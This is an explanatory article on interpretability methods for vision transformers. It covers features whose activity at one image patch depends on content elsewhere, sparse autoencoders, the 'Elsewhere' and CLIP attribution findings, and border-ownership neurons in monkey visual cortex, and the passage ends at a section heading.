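# Context-Defined Features and the Mislocation of Concepts in Interpretability

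## What does it mean to say that a feature is about the place where it is active?

A context-defined feature is a pattern of activity inside a neural network that appears at one place in the input because of something at another place. In a photograph of a rabbit on grass, such a feature might be active on the grass but not on the rabbit, and disappear if someone edits out the rabbit. Researchers in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to work out what the numbers inside a trained network represent, rely heavily on pictures of where a feature is active. A person who trusts such a picture in this case will conclude that the feature is about grass, even though it depends on the rabbit.

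### Tokens and self-attention

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models and many vision models. A transformer works on tokens, which in text are pieces of words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into equal squares called patches, multiplies each patch's pixel values by a learned matrix and adds a code for the patch's position. The result is one vector per patch, and "token" can mean either the patch or the vector that the model keeps for it. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies DINOv2-B, a vision model with 261 tokens per image, each a vector of 768 numbers. Of these tokens, 256 belong to patches. The other five, which have no patch, are a class token that summarizes the whole image and four extra tokens called registers. The numbers in these vectors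 are the model's activations, and they change from layer to layer.

Part of each layer processes every token separately. Self-attention is the part that moves information between positions. For token *i*, an attention head computes a set of weights $a_{ij}$, one for each token *j*, which add up to one. It then forms the weighted sum

$$r_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

where $v_j$ is a linear transformation of token *j*'s vector, and adds a transformed copy of $r_i$ to token *i*'s vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this as reading from one token and writing to another, and they suspect that a position's vector often sets aside room for information about other tokens. Suppose a grass token in the rabbit photograph has a large weight on the rabbit's head. After that layer its vector holds some information about the rabbit.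 The patch of pixels still shows only grass.

### Features, sparse autoencoders and probes

Nobody can read 768 numbers directly, and taking them one at a time is of limited help because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) gives the example of a neuron in an image model that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The paper explains this by saying that networks represent more properties than they have neurons, and so represent each one with its own combination of neurons. Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations (sometimes a single neuron) whose strength they take as a sign that something is present.

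The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network trained to rewrite activation vectors. Its encoder takes a vector $h$ and computes a strength for every feature in a large dictionary:

$$z_k = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_k \cdot (h - b) + c_k\big)$$

Here $e_k$ is the direction that the encoder checks for feature *k*, $b$ and $c_k$ are learned offsets, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the features that remain:

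$$h \approx b + \sum_k z_k d_k$$

where $d_k$ is the direction that feature *k* contributes. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty $\lambda \sum_k z_k$ on total activity. The penalty produces the sparsity: it is cheaper to describe each vector with a few features than with many. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model, with dictionaries of up to 131,072 features. For DINOv2-B, Fel and colleagues used 32,000 features and replaced the penalty with a limit of eight active features per token, which still accounted for more than 88% of the variance in the activations.

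An SAE of this kind handles one vector at a time. Fel and colleagues pooled the tokens of all their training images into one list before fitting the dictionary. The training objective does not distinguish between information from a token's own patch and information that self-attention brought in from other tokens. A feature describes the contents of a vector, and the interpreter adds the link from that vector to a patch of pixels.

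The same goes for probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a chosen property, such as whether a text is in French. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes whose labels nobody knows yet. A researcher chooses a probe's label before finding its direction, but has to work out an SAE feature's label after the direction has been found.

### Three questions behind one heatmap

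To label a feature, researchers usually compute its strength at every token and lay the values over the image as colours, producing an activation map. *D-Scope* (2026), which studies image-generating transformers, shows the next step. For each feature and image, it picks the token with the largest activation and extracts a patch centred on the matching spot in the image. The collected patches serve as the feature's "visual evidence". If they all show grass, the natural label is "grass".

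That label rests on a guess about three separate things: where the feature is active, what in the input made it active, and what its activity does to the model's output. In the rabbit photograph, the feature could be active on the grass, but because of the rabbit, and it could raise the score for the class "rabbit". An activation map shows only where the feature is active.

Finding what made the feature active requires attribution, a family of methods that assign credit for a result to parts of the input or to internal features. The simplest method covers one patch of the input at a time and records how far the feature's value drops. Others trace contributions backwards through the network. Applied to a feature's value, these methods produce a cause map, which shows how much each part of the input contributes to that value.

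Measuring a feature's effect on the output requires a different experiment. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) set a feature to zero, held everything else in that layer fixed and measured how the language model's predictions changed. They chose features whose weights pointed to a coherent group of output words, and paired each with a comparison feature of matched size that was active at the same position. Removing a chosen feature shifted the score of its top word by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, while removing the comparison feature shifted that word's score by 0.02 to 0.13. Two features can therefore be active on the same token but have very different effects on a given prediction. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) similarly distinguishes features that are more sensitive to the input from features that have more influence on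 the output.

Some popular heatmaps conflate these questions. Grad-CAM, a method from 2010s image recognition, multiplies each map of where activity occurs by a measure of that map's influence on the score for a class, then adds the maps up. The calculation does not include what in the image caused the activity. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, found 175 papers that had applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers, most without fully explaining how.

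### The usual assumption and its origin

All these readings assume that a feature represents the content of the token where it is most active. Fel and colleagues call this the "unspoken assumption" of heatmaps. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) finds it in every approach it surveys for labelling vision SAE features, whether the approach ranks whole images or single patches.

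The assumption is a sensible inheritance from convolutional networks, the older standard for vision. A convolutional layer computes each output value from a small window of the layer below. The part of the image that can influence a unit is its receptive field, and Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its width as

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l} (m_l - 1) \prod_{i<l} s_i$$

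where $m_l$ is the width of the window in layer *l* and $s_i$ is the step by which the window moves in layer *i*. With two layers of three-pixel windows and steps of one pixel, the receptive field is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 pixels wide. Whatever made a unit in the second layer active lies within two pixels of its centre. Anything outside the field has no effect on the unit at all. For such a layer, "where is it active?" and "what made it active?" have the same answer, to within a couple of pixels, and no experiment is needed to establish it.

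In the deeper layers of convolutional networks, a feature's location already did not guarantee that its cause was nearby. Araujo and colleagues put the receptive field at the end of AlexNet at 195 pixels and that of ResNet-50 at 483, which is more than twice the width of the 224-pixel images such networks usually process. Location was still a fair guide to cause, because pixels near the centre of the field have the most influence. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed for simplified networks that influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. The width of that curve grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the full field grows in proportion to the number of layers, so the area with most of the influence becomes a smaller fraction of the field as networks get deeper.

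Self-attention, which has no such window, lets any token draw on any other in a single step. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* reports that some heads in the lowest layers of trained models already attend to most of the image. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, averaged attention distances over 5,000 examples and found both short-range and long-range heads in the lowest layers, but only long-range heads in the highest. A token's receptive field can therefore be the entire image after the first self-attention layer.

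The habit survived the change of architecture mostly because it still works much of the time. Each layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it, so the patch's original content carries forward. Raghu and colleagues found that even in the last block a token resembles its own part of the image more than other parts, and that this match is sharper than in a ResNet. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) also reports that spatial information survives until the last layer, which blends the tokens together. After that blending, a single patch token was enough to classify 75.75% of test images correctly, averaged over patches. Any one patch's token, even one from the background, then carries much of the model's information about the whole image.

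In a transformer, many features are about the place where they are active, but some are not, and the activation map does not show which. The assumption cannot be applied to the class token at all. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) points out that this token has no location in the image, so there is no patch to crop.

### A definition

Write $z_k(p, x)$ for the activity of feature *k* at position *p* on input *x*, and $A_k(q, p)$ for the contribution of input position *q* to that activity. If the contribution comes from covering patches, then

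$$A_k(q, p) = z_k(p, x) - z_k(p, x \text{ with } q \text{ covered})$$

Han and colleagues use a similar quantity, but with gradual or traced contributions instead of simple covering. An activation map plots $z_k(p, x)$ for each position *p* in the image. A cause map fixes *p*, usually at the most active token, and plots $A_k(q, p)$ for each position *q*.

The usual assumption holds when $A_k(q, p)$ is large only for *q* at or near *p*. One can put a number on this by taking the share of the total contribution, ignoring signs, that comes from the neighbourhood of *p*:

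$$\text{local share} = \frac{\sum_{q \text{ near } p} |A_k(q, p)|}{\sum_{q} |A_k(q, p)|}$$

A feature is context-defined when a substantial part of its activity at a token depends on input elsewhere, so that the share depending on input at or near the token is well below one. Applying this definition requires choosing how close input must be to count as near and how low the share must be. For example, a feature for rabbit ears will draw on the patches next to the ear, and calling that a mislocation would be pedantic.

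Suppose three features have the same activation map on the rabbit photograph, bright on the grass and dark on the rabbit. We can distinguish them with two edits.

| What the feature represents | Paint out the rabbit, keep the grass | Replace the grass at the token with sand, keep the rabbit | Local share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | Stays active | Goes silent | 1 |
| Grass with a rabbit nearby | Goes silent | Goes silent | ½ |
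| A rabbit somewhere else in the picture | Goes silent | Stays active | 0 |

The shares are for an idealised case in which the whole rabbit counts as one position, outside the token's neighbourhood. The ½ arises because a feature that needs two things loses all its activity if you remove either one, so each gets full credit and the credits add up to twice the activity.

The usual reading is correct for the feature that represents grass. This feature is about the background, and a picture of a lawn would activate it just as well.

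With "grass with a rabbit nearby", the label "grass" is half right. Features of this mixed sort are common in language models. Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred features in one dictionary that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different setting; one of them is active on "the" in mathematical prose. The word has to be there and so does the mathematics around it. (Bricken and colleagues also speak of "context features", which are active throughout a certain kind of text, such as DNA sequences. The name is close to "context-defined", but the idea is broader: the token under such a feature may itself be a piece of the DNA.)

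A feature that signals a rabbit elsewhere in the image would be active on sand, snow or a kitchen floor as well as on grass, provided the token does not fall on the rabbit itself. "Grass" is therefore the wrong label for it. The "Elsewhere" concepts that Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2 have this form. Neuroscientists study a related phenomenon called border ownership, the assignment of an edge to the object on one side of it.

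An attentive person might still catch the mistake without editing any images. Across thousands of photographs, a true grass feature will be active on lawns without rabbits, while a feature that signals rabbits will be active on snow and carpet when a rabbit is nearby. But cropping tightly around the most active token can remove the part of the photograph that shows whether a rabbit is there.

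## What happens when activation maps are compared with causes in vision models?

Two research groups have computed both kinds of map for large vision transformers, and each found features for which the maps disagree. Fel and colleagues studied DINOv2, which learns from photographs without labels or captions, and found features that are active around the object that activates them. Han and colleagues studied CLIP, which learns to match photographs with their captions, and found features that are active in places with no obvious relation to the cause.

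### "Elsewhere" concepts in DINOv2

Fel and colleagues came across the pattern while asking which of their 32,000 SAE features a classifier uses. DINOv2 itself has no classes, so one adds a linear classifier on top, which multiplies the activations by a matrix of weights. Write $A$ for the activations, with one row per token, and $W$ for the weights, with one row per class. The SAE approximates $A$ by $ZD$, where $Z$ holds the feature strengths and $D$ the feature directions. The class scores then become

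$$Y = AW^\top \approx (ZD)W^\top = ZW', \qquad W' = DW^\top$$

The entry $W'_{kc}$ is the amount that one unit of feature *k* adds to the score for class *c*. Multiplying it by the feature's average strength gives the feature's importance for that class:

$$\text{importance}_{kc} = \mathbb{E}[z_k]\, W'_{kc}$$

The paper writes this measure as $\mathbb{E}(Z)W'$. For a linear classifier, it is proportional to the change in score when features are hidden.

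The average covers all tokens. DINOv2's classifier uses the mean of all the patch tokens, joined to the class token, so a patch of lawn counts as much as a patch of rabbit. Suppose a rabbit fills 30 of the 256 patches. A feature with strength 1 on the other 226 patches adds about as much to the mean as a feature with strength 7.5 on the rabbit's 30. A feature can therefore rank high by being weakly active over a large area. This matches how the classifier combines patches, so it isn't a flaw in the measure, and it helps explain how a feature that is inactive on the rabbit can rank so high for the class "rabbit".

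Fel and colleagues found such features near the top of the ranking for many classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Alongside features for an animal or its parts, they found one that was active across much of the picture but not on the animal. They named it an "Elsewhere" concept, and it is among the three most important features in the classes they illustrate (rabbit, fox and cat).

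The dull explanation would be that these are background features. Rabbits often sit on grass, so a classifier might count grass as evidence for a rabbit. Fel and colleagues tested this with RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records what happens to a chosen value, here the strength of the feature. They ran the model 8,000 times for each map. The score of a location *i* is the average strength over all the masks that left that location visible:

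$$\Gamma(i) = \mathbb{E}_m\big[f(x \odot m) \mid m_i = 1\big]$$

Here $x$ is the image, $m$ is a random mask of ones and zeros, and $f$ is the model followed by the SAE. $\Gamma(i)$ is close to the average over all masks if the feature does not depend on what is at $i$, and higher if the feature relies on what is there. For a grass feature, the grass would be brightest in the resulting map. For the "Elsewhere" concepts, the animal was brightest, and the feature vanished when the masking removed the animal.

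This is good evidence that the feature depends on the animal, but weaker evidence that it ignores the background. RISE needs a single number for each masked image, while a feature has a separate value at every patch, and the description of the test does not make clear whether that number came from one token or a total over many. If a feature for "grass with a rabbit nearby" is active on 150 patches of grass, hiding one patch removes about 1/150 of the total activity, while hiding the rabbit removes all of it. A cause map for the total would therefore be bright on the rabbit and almost dark on the grass. A feature that is active on any surface when a rabbit is elsewhere in the image would produce the same pattern. A map for a single token would distinguish the two, because the grass under that token would also be bright for the grass feature. Replacing the grass with sand would be a simpler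 way to determine whether the feature depends on grass.

The paper does not report how many of the 32,000 features are "Elsewhere" concepts. It describes the number of ImageNet's 1,000 classes that have one near the top only as "a wide range", and its figure covers three classes, all furry mammals. This evidence, from one model and one dictionary, is too limited to support the first version's description of the pattern as "a fundamental computational strategy employed by vision transformers".

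In the version published at ICLR in 2026, Fel and colleagues more cautiously describe the masking result as "suggestive of a causal effect" and allow for two readings. They prefer to read the feature as a conditional negation, meaning that there is a rabbit in the picture but this patch is not part of it. Alternatively, the background tokens hold some of the evidence for the class, and nothing in the model represents "not here". Both readings predict activity on the lawn that depends on the rabbit. They differ over why the feature is inactive on the rabbit itself, a question that RISE does not address.

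### Tracing CLIP features back to patches

Han and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each layer of CLIP ViT-L/14, on 500 million image patches per layer. To find what caused a feature's activity at a given token, they mainly used AttnLRP. This method divides the feature's value among the inputs to the last computation in proportion to their contributions, then repeats the division backward through the layers, along the attention weights, until it reaches the image patches. It takes one forward and one backward pass, compared with 8,000 passes for RISE. However, AttnLRP doesn't test causes by changing the image, and its map can change with the rule used to divide credit.

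Han and colleagues checked the cause maps with insertion tests. Each test starts with a blank image and adds patches of the original, starting with those ranked most important, while recording how quickly the feature regains its strength. A better ranking restores the feature with fewer patches, so the area under the recovery curve serves as a score. The group compared rankings from the cause maps with a ranking by how active the feature had been at each patch. The cause maps scored higher across the layers, and AttnLRP did best of the four attribution methods they tried.

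An insertion test shows which patches are enough to reactivate a feature, but it does not show that the feature needs them. The test images, a few patches on a blank canvas, are also unlike any that CLIP was trained on. Cause maps did slightly better even for ordinary features that activate on the thing they represent, so a better insertion score alone does not indicate a displaced feature. Kim and colleagues made more cautious claims in their 2026 extension. They report that cause maps "generally" outperform activation ranking, disclaim "formal causal identification", and rename the method from Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE) to Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation (CAFE). This caution seems right, because their maps are well-supported hypotheses about causes that editing the image would test.

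To estimate how often the two maps disagree, Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand and flagged those whose most active patches did not match the cause map. The few they flagged before layer 9 were all features of the class token, which has no location in the image. The share of flagged features rose steeply in the later layers and peaked at about 14% in layer 22. Many of the flagged features in those layers represented abstract or composite things, such as a knight in armour.

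The rise with depth makes sense, since each layer of self-attention gives information another chance to move. The 14% figure is a rough estimate. Fourteen out of a random hundred would be compatible with a true share from about 9% to 22%, and the first hundred features may not be a random sample. Han and colleagues used a Matryoshka SAE, which usually trains its earliest features to reconstruct the activations without the rest. Those features tend to be the most general in the dictionary, and general features may be displaced more often than specific ones. They also acknowledge that deciding by eye whether two maps match is subjective.

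Han and colleagues' main example is a feature they labelled "Despair". In one photograph that activates it, pills lie spilled, but the most active token belongs to a patch of floor in the background, so cropping the image around that token shows only floor. The four images that activate the feature most do not clarify what it represents, because the activity spreads over several distant regions with nothing obvious in common. Tracing the floor token's value back through the network leads to the pills. Han and colleagues conclude that the feature requires both spilled pills and a frowning face, a combination they summarize as "despair". By contrast, a layer 22 feature for frowning faces is active on the frowns themselves, so this displacement does not affect every feature in a late layer.

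The label "Despair" is more speculative than the location of the cause, because a feature for medicine, or for things scattered on a surface, could produce a similar cause map in that photograph. The label would gain support if the feature stopped activating when the face was painted out and the pills remained, and also when the pills were painted out and the face remained.

Kim and colleagues also describe a feature in layer 22 that seems to represent the number three. Its most active patches are in apparently arbitrary places. The cause maps mark three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit "3" on a ball in a third. No single patch in the first two images contains three of anything, so if the label is right, cropping around a token could not have revealed what the feature represents. CLIP learned from captions, in which "three dogs" and "number three"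 share a word, which may explain why the feature also responds to the digit. One could test the label by painting out one of the dogs, or adding a third, and checking whether the feature stops activating.

### Inversion and scatter

These findings describe two different patterns, so 14% is not the share of features that behave like an "Elsewhere" concept. An "Elsewhere" concept has a fixed spatial relation to its cause, since its activation map is roughly the negative of the object's outline. This pattern could be called inversion. The activity of "Despair" or "three" is scattered. It may fall on the floor in one picture and on a dog in the next, and knowing where the cause is does not help predict where the activity will be.

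Crops from an inverted feature can look consistent, for example by all showing lawns, which leads an interpreter to a plausible but wrong label. Crops from a scattered feature have no common theme, so an interpreter is more likely to notice a problem or dismiss the feature as meaningless.

Scatter in CLIP has some independent support. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) found SAE features whose activity moves unpredictably across the image when the crop shifts by a single patch. Fel and colleagues' result is more or less the only evidence of inversion among SAE features, and neither group measured how common it is. Han and colleagues may have flagged some inverted features, but they counted every kind of mismatch together. Measuring inversion would require images with the objects outlined. For each feature and class, one would average the activity on the object, elsewhere in the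 image, and after removing the object, then count the features that are high only in the second case.

The results for the two models may differ partly because of the models' design. Fel and colleagues used a version of DINOv2 with register tokens, which let the model store information about the whole image outside the image patches. Standard CLIP has no register tokens. The groups also used different SAEs and attribution methods. Running both analyses on both models would separate these explanations.

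### Could the SAE have produced the pattern?

Both groups obtained their features from SAEs, which have biases of their own. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026), which Fel co-wrote, identifies a relevant one. A standard SAE processes one token at a time, so shuffling an image's patches and their feature strengths in the same way doesn't change the training loss. In statistical terms, the objective treats the features of neighbouring patches as independent. Real activations are not independent in this way. In DINOv2, a patch's true neighbours predict its vector better than the same number of patches drawn at random from the same image.

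Mencattini and colleagues argue that this mismatch makes SAEs break concepts into fragments. Several features together represent one concept, neighbouring patches of the same region activate different features, and a feature's activation map has holes inside the object it should cover.

Those holes could explain half of the "Elsewhere" pattern. Suppose that DINOv2 stores the information "there is a rabbit in this picture" in every token, including those on the rabbit. A patch of plain lawn needs few of the eight or so features that Fel and colleagues' SAE allows per token, which leaves room for the one that signals the rabbit's presence. On the rabbit itself, features for ears, fur and outline compete for the same places and may crowd it out. The activation map would then have a rabbit-shaped hole, even though the model does not represent "not here". As a precaution, Fel and colleagues built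 each feature direction from averages of real activations, which makes the dictionary more reproducible across training runs. But Mencattini and colleagues point out that this leaves the independence assumption in place.

The objection does not apply to the other half of the pattern, the dependence on the rabbit. Suppose a feature is active on a patch of lawn but becomes inactive when someone removes the rabbit, even though the patch's pixels stay the same. A trained SAE with a fixed activity threshold computes a token's features from that token's vector alone, so the vector must have changed. Information about the rabbit therefore reached the lawn token inside DINOv2, before the SAE was applied. The SAE can affect how that information is divided into features, and it can make a feature look absent where the model still has the signal, but it cannot create the lawn token's dependence on the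 rabbit.

Mencattini and colleagues also built an alternative, Spatial-SAE, which could help to decide where the holes come from. It splits each token's features into a smooth part, which should resemble that of neighbouring patches, and a local part for boundaries and small details. For the smooth part, training adds a penalty proportional to

$$\sum_{i,j \text{ neighbours}} w_{ij}\, \lVert s_i - s_j \rVert^2$$

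where $s_i$ holds the smooth feature strengths at patch *i* and $w_{ij}$ says how closely two patches are linked. On activations from DINOv2 ViT-B/14, for one common type of SAE, this raised a score for how well features detect annotated classes from 57.5 to 65.4. A measure of how consistently the features cover a region rose from 15.5 to 25.9. The price was a less accurate reconstruction, mostly of fine detail.

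These scores reward features that lie on the annotated object, so an "Elsewhere" concept would count as a bad rabbit detector and be overlooked. The smoothness penalty treats both kinds of feature equally, because it penalises differences between neighbours, and a map that is 1 on the rabbit and 0 around it has exactly as many of those as the reverse. If one trained a Spatial-SAE on the model that Fel and colleagues used and the rabbit-shaped holes remained, the independence assumption probably would not be the cause. If the holes filled in, it would be hard to defend describing the features as negation. The sparsity penalty would still favour features that cover a small area, so a complete absence of "Elsewhere" features would be harder to interpret.

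### Evidence without SAEs

Some researchers have found inverted maps without using an SAE. In CLIP, one can compare each patch's token with a caption's vector and display the similarities as a heatmap. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023) reports that these heatmaps tend to highlight the background more than the named object, an effect it calls "opposite visualization".

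In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) tested dozens of models by scoring every image patch with a direction that people had chosen in advance. The direction was given by the classifier's weights for the correct class or, in CLIP and its relatives, by the vector for a caption such as "a photo of a cat". They called an image aligned if its object patches scored higher on average than its background patches. Only 4.3% of images were aligned for CLIP ViT-L/14, and no model trained on captions exceeded 22.5%. Most ordinary classifiers had high rates, such as 98.4% for a standard ViT-B/16, but the rate was 6.4% for a highly accurate ViT-B/16 trained with a different optimisation method. Schaffer and colleagues also proved that, in a toy one-layer transformer, some weights that implement the best possible classifier produce aligned maps and others produce inverted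 ones. Good performance on the task therefore does not determine where in the image the evidence will appear.

So inversion is not limited to SAEs, but it varies by model. CLIP, where Han and colleagues described scatter, is strongly inverted in this test, while the DINOv2-B with registers that Fel and colleagues studied is aligned on 97.9% of images.

The two DINOv2 results can both be true. A patch's score for "rabbit" is a sum over all its features. If the features for ears and fur add 5 on the rabbit, and an "Elsewhere" concept adds 2 on the lawn, the total is higher on the rabbit even though one of the main contributors is inverted. Still, the test that comes closest to a supervised version of Fel and colleagues' analysis does not support them in the model they used. Results for the larger DINOv2-L are more mixed, with 63.5% of images aligned without registers and 41.1% with them. In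 the next-to-last layer of the version without registers, the maps for animals are inverted and those for other classes are neither aligned nor inverted.

Inverted scores also do not prove that a background patch's score depends on the object. A patch of savanna might score high for "elephant" because elephants live there, and Schaffer and colleagues did not remove the elephants to check. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) comes closer to showing this dependence. In a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels, background patches had most of the highest scores on a measure of how strongly a patch's token correlates with the class token. Masking the top-scoring patches in the input did not reduce accuracy, even when more than half of all patches were masked, and sometimes raised it slightly. The paper concludes that information about the foreground had spread into the background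 tokens. This is plausible, since the classifier evidently did not need the pixels under those tokens. But redundant clues in the background would also produce high-scoring patches that the classifier could do without.

Kumar and Jain (2026), in *Object Context Leaves a Halo*, studied raw DINOv2 tokens, including those of the version that Fel and colleagues used. They ran each patch through the model twice with identical pixels, once within the full photograph and once within a smaller crop, and measured how far its token's vector moved. In the middle layers, background tokens within 4 to 16 pixels of an object moved 32% to 67% more than tokens at least 64 pixels away, depending on the model. Much of this difference reflected position, because objects tend to be near the centre of photographs. Among tokens at the same position in the image, the difference disappeared in the two models without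 registers but remained in the two with registers, at 8% for the smaller model and 20% for DINOv2-B.

This shows, without using an SAE, that the surroundings of an object affect raw background tokens differently from the rest of the background. The effect is much more limited than an "Elsewhere" concept. The excess disappears beyond about 16 pixels, little more than one patch width, and shrinks towards the model's output, whereas the activity that Fel and colleagues describe spreads over much of the picture. Cropping also changes a token's position code, and it may remove any part of the scene, not only the object. The comparison would miss a signal equally strong across the whole background, because near and distant tokens would change by the same amount. The weak result near the output therefore does not count against "Elsewhere" concepts.

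Raw neurons could provide stronger evidence. The test would be to check each of the 768 numbers in DINOv2-B's tokens for any that are high off the rabbit, low on it, and back to their usual level after the rabbit is removed. Finding some would show, without relying on a dictionary, that inversion exists in the model. A failure to find any would be much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because Fel and colleagues report that their feature directions are spread over many of these numbers.

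A supervised direction would be a fairer test. One could take pairs of photographs, with the rabbit and with it edited out, and train a probe to tell them apart from the background tokens alone. Some of the edits should instead paint out a similar-sized piece of background, so that the probe cannot succeed by recognising traces of the editing. Success on new photographs would show that background tokens contain a readable signal of the rabbit's presence. This is likely, given the earlier finding that a single patch token is often enough to classify a whole image.

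The informative test applies the same probe to the tokens on the rabbit, which were not used to train it. These tokens differ from lawn tokens in many other ways, so the test needs a baseline of tokens on other objects, in pictures with and without rabbits. If the rabbit's tokens score high, DINOv2 signals the presence of a rabbit everywhere, and the hole in the activation map comes from the SAE. If they score as low as tokens from pictures without a rabbit, the inversion comes from the model. A quicker check, which needs no new training, is to measure the strength of Fel and colleagues' existing "Elsewhere" concept on the rabbit before the limit of eight features sets the weaker ones to zero.

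## How does the visual cortex mark which side of an edge belongs to an object?

Some neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys respond to an object's edge at a rate that depends on which side of the edge the object is on, even though most of the object lies outside the spot in the image that the neuron responds to. These neurons are the closest biological parallel to the "Elsewhere" concepts that Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2. The evidence for the neurons is stronger, because experimenters could move the object while leaving the spot unchanged. The parallel is only partial, because an "Elsewhere" concept depends on a particular kind of object, such as a rabbit, and is active across much of the picture.

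Visual signals enter the cortex at area V1, then continue to V2 and V4. Each neuron in these areas has a classical receptive field, the small region of the visual field where a stimulus can make the neuron fire by itself. Many of these neurons respond best to an edge at a particular angle. In the V2 experiments, the fields were typically about half a degree wide, roughly a quarter of the width of a thumb at arm's length.

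### The identical-edge experiment

When a vase stands in front of a wall, the edge between them belongs to the vase, and the wall continues behind it. This relation is called border ownership. Someone who saw only a tiny piece of the edge through a hole in a card could not tell which side it belonged to.

In *Coding of border ownership in monkey visual cortex* (2000), Zhou, Friedman and von der Heydt tested whether single neurons carry information about which side of an edge belongs to an object. They recorded from awake macaques while one edge of a square lay in a neuron's classical receptive field. An edge that is light on the left and dark on the right could be the right side of a light square or the left side of a dark one. The receptive field contains the same image in both cases, so any consistent difference in firing must depend on what lies outside it.

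The two squares also differ in brightness, however, and a neuron might simply fire more when there is a light square nearby. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated each display with the contrast reversed, which gives four conditions. The firing rates in this table are invented:

| Square | Edge in the receptive field | Spikes per second |
|---|---|---|
| Light, on the left | Light left, dark right | 48 |
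| Dark, on the right | Light left, dark right | 16 |
| Dark, on the left | Dark left, light right | 12 |
| Light, on the right | Dark left, light right | 4 |

This neuron fires more when the square is to the left of the edge, whichever side is lighter. It also fires more when the left side is lighter. Many real neurons have both preferences.

Contrast reversal also played a part in the discovery. Von der Heydt (2015), in *Figure–ground organization and the emergence of proto-objects in the visual cortex*, recalls a cell that responded to the same side of two squares, one visible only through stereoscopic depth and the other through ordinary contrast. At first he assumed the match was a coincidence. When a second cell behaved the same way, he swapped the colours of the square and its background, and the cell still responded more strongly to the same side.

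Zhou and colleagues found that which side of an edge the square was on significantly affected the responses of more than half of the neurons in V2 and V4, and 18% of those in the top layers of V1. The effect appeared less than 25 milliseconds after a neuron began to respond. In V2 and V4 it barely depended on the square's size, up to 21 degrees, the largest the display allowed. O'Herron and von der Heydt (2013) note that each selective neuron has a fixed preferred side. For any edge, other neurons have the opposite preference.

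### The border ownership index

To compare neurons that fire at very different rates, researchers divide the difference between the two sides by their sum:

$$\text{border ownership index} = \frac{R_1 - R_2}{R_1 + R_2}$$

$R_1$ is the neuron's average response over both contrasts when the square is on one side, and $R_2$ is the same average when the square is on the other. For the neuron in the table, $R_1$ is (48 + 12)/2 = 30 and $R_2$ is (16 + 4)/2 = 10, so the index is 20/40 = 0.5. An index of 0 means the side makes no difference, and an index of 1 means the neuron fires for only one side.

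The averaging keeps a neuron's preference for contrast from being mistaken for a preference for where the object is. A neuron might fire 40 times a second when the light side of the edge is on the left and 10 times when it is on the right, wherever the square is. Tests with only light squares would give 40 for a square on the left and 10 for a square on the right, and so an index of 0.6. With all four displays, both averages are 25 and the index is 0.

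An index above zero can also arise by chance, especially in neurons that fire rarely. Franken and Reynolds (2021), in *Columnar processing of border ownership in primate visual cortex*, therefore compared each neuron's index with the values obtained after shuffling the labels of the displays. One of their example neurons had an index of 0.38, meaning it fired a little over twice as much for its preferred side. Papers don't all use the same denominator, so indices from different papers may not be comparable.

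### The same texture inside and outside a figure

A related effect concerns surfaces. When a screen is covered with short parallel lines, except for a square patch where the lines run at a different angle, people see the patch as a figure on a background. By changing the angles and the position of the patch, an experimenter can place identical lines in a neuron's receptive field that belong to the figure in one display and to the background in another.

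Victor Lamme reported in 1995 that V1 neurons respond more strongly to a texture when it belongs to the figure, an effect called figure-ground modulation. According to von der Heydt's review, *Visual cortical processing* (2023), this effect starts about 50 milliseconds after a neuron's first response, whereas the average border ownership signal in V2 lags by only about 15 milliseconds. In figure-ground modulation, the same neuron can fire more for a figure and less for a background, while border ownership involves pairs of neurons with opposite preferred sides, and the difference between their responses indicates which side owns the edge.

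A stronger response to the figure could mean that the figure raises activity, that the background lowers it, or both. Distinguishing these requires a third display with a uniform texture. *Feed-Forward Segmentation of Figure-Ground and Assignment of Border-Ownership* (Supèr, Romeo and Keil, 2010) reports that, in monkeys, responses to the figure are stronger than responses to a uniform texture, and responses to the background are weaker. More recent studies, summarised in *Population coding of figure and ground in natural image patches*, suggest that separate processes in V1 and V4 produce the enhancement and the suppression.

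The suppression is relevant to "Elsewhere" concepts because it changes a neuron's response to a patch of background when a figure appears somewhere else. But it has the opposite sign, because these neurons become less active on the background when the object is present. So although Lamme's effect shows that the brain treats the same local texture differently in figures and backgrounds, it is not a biological example of an inverted activation map.

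### Context changes the response but cannot start it

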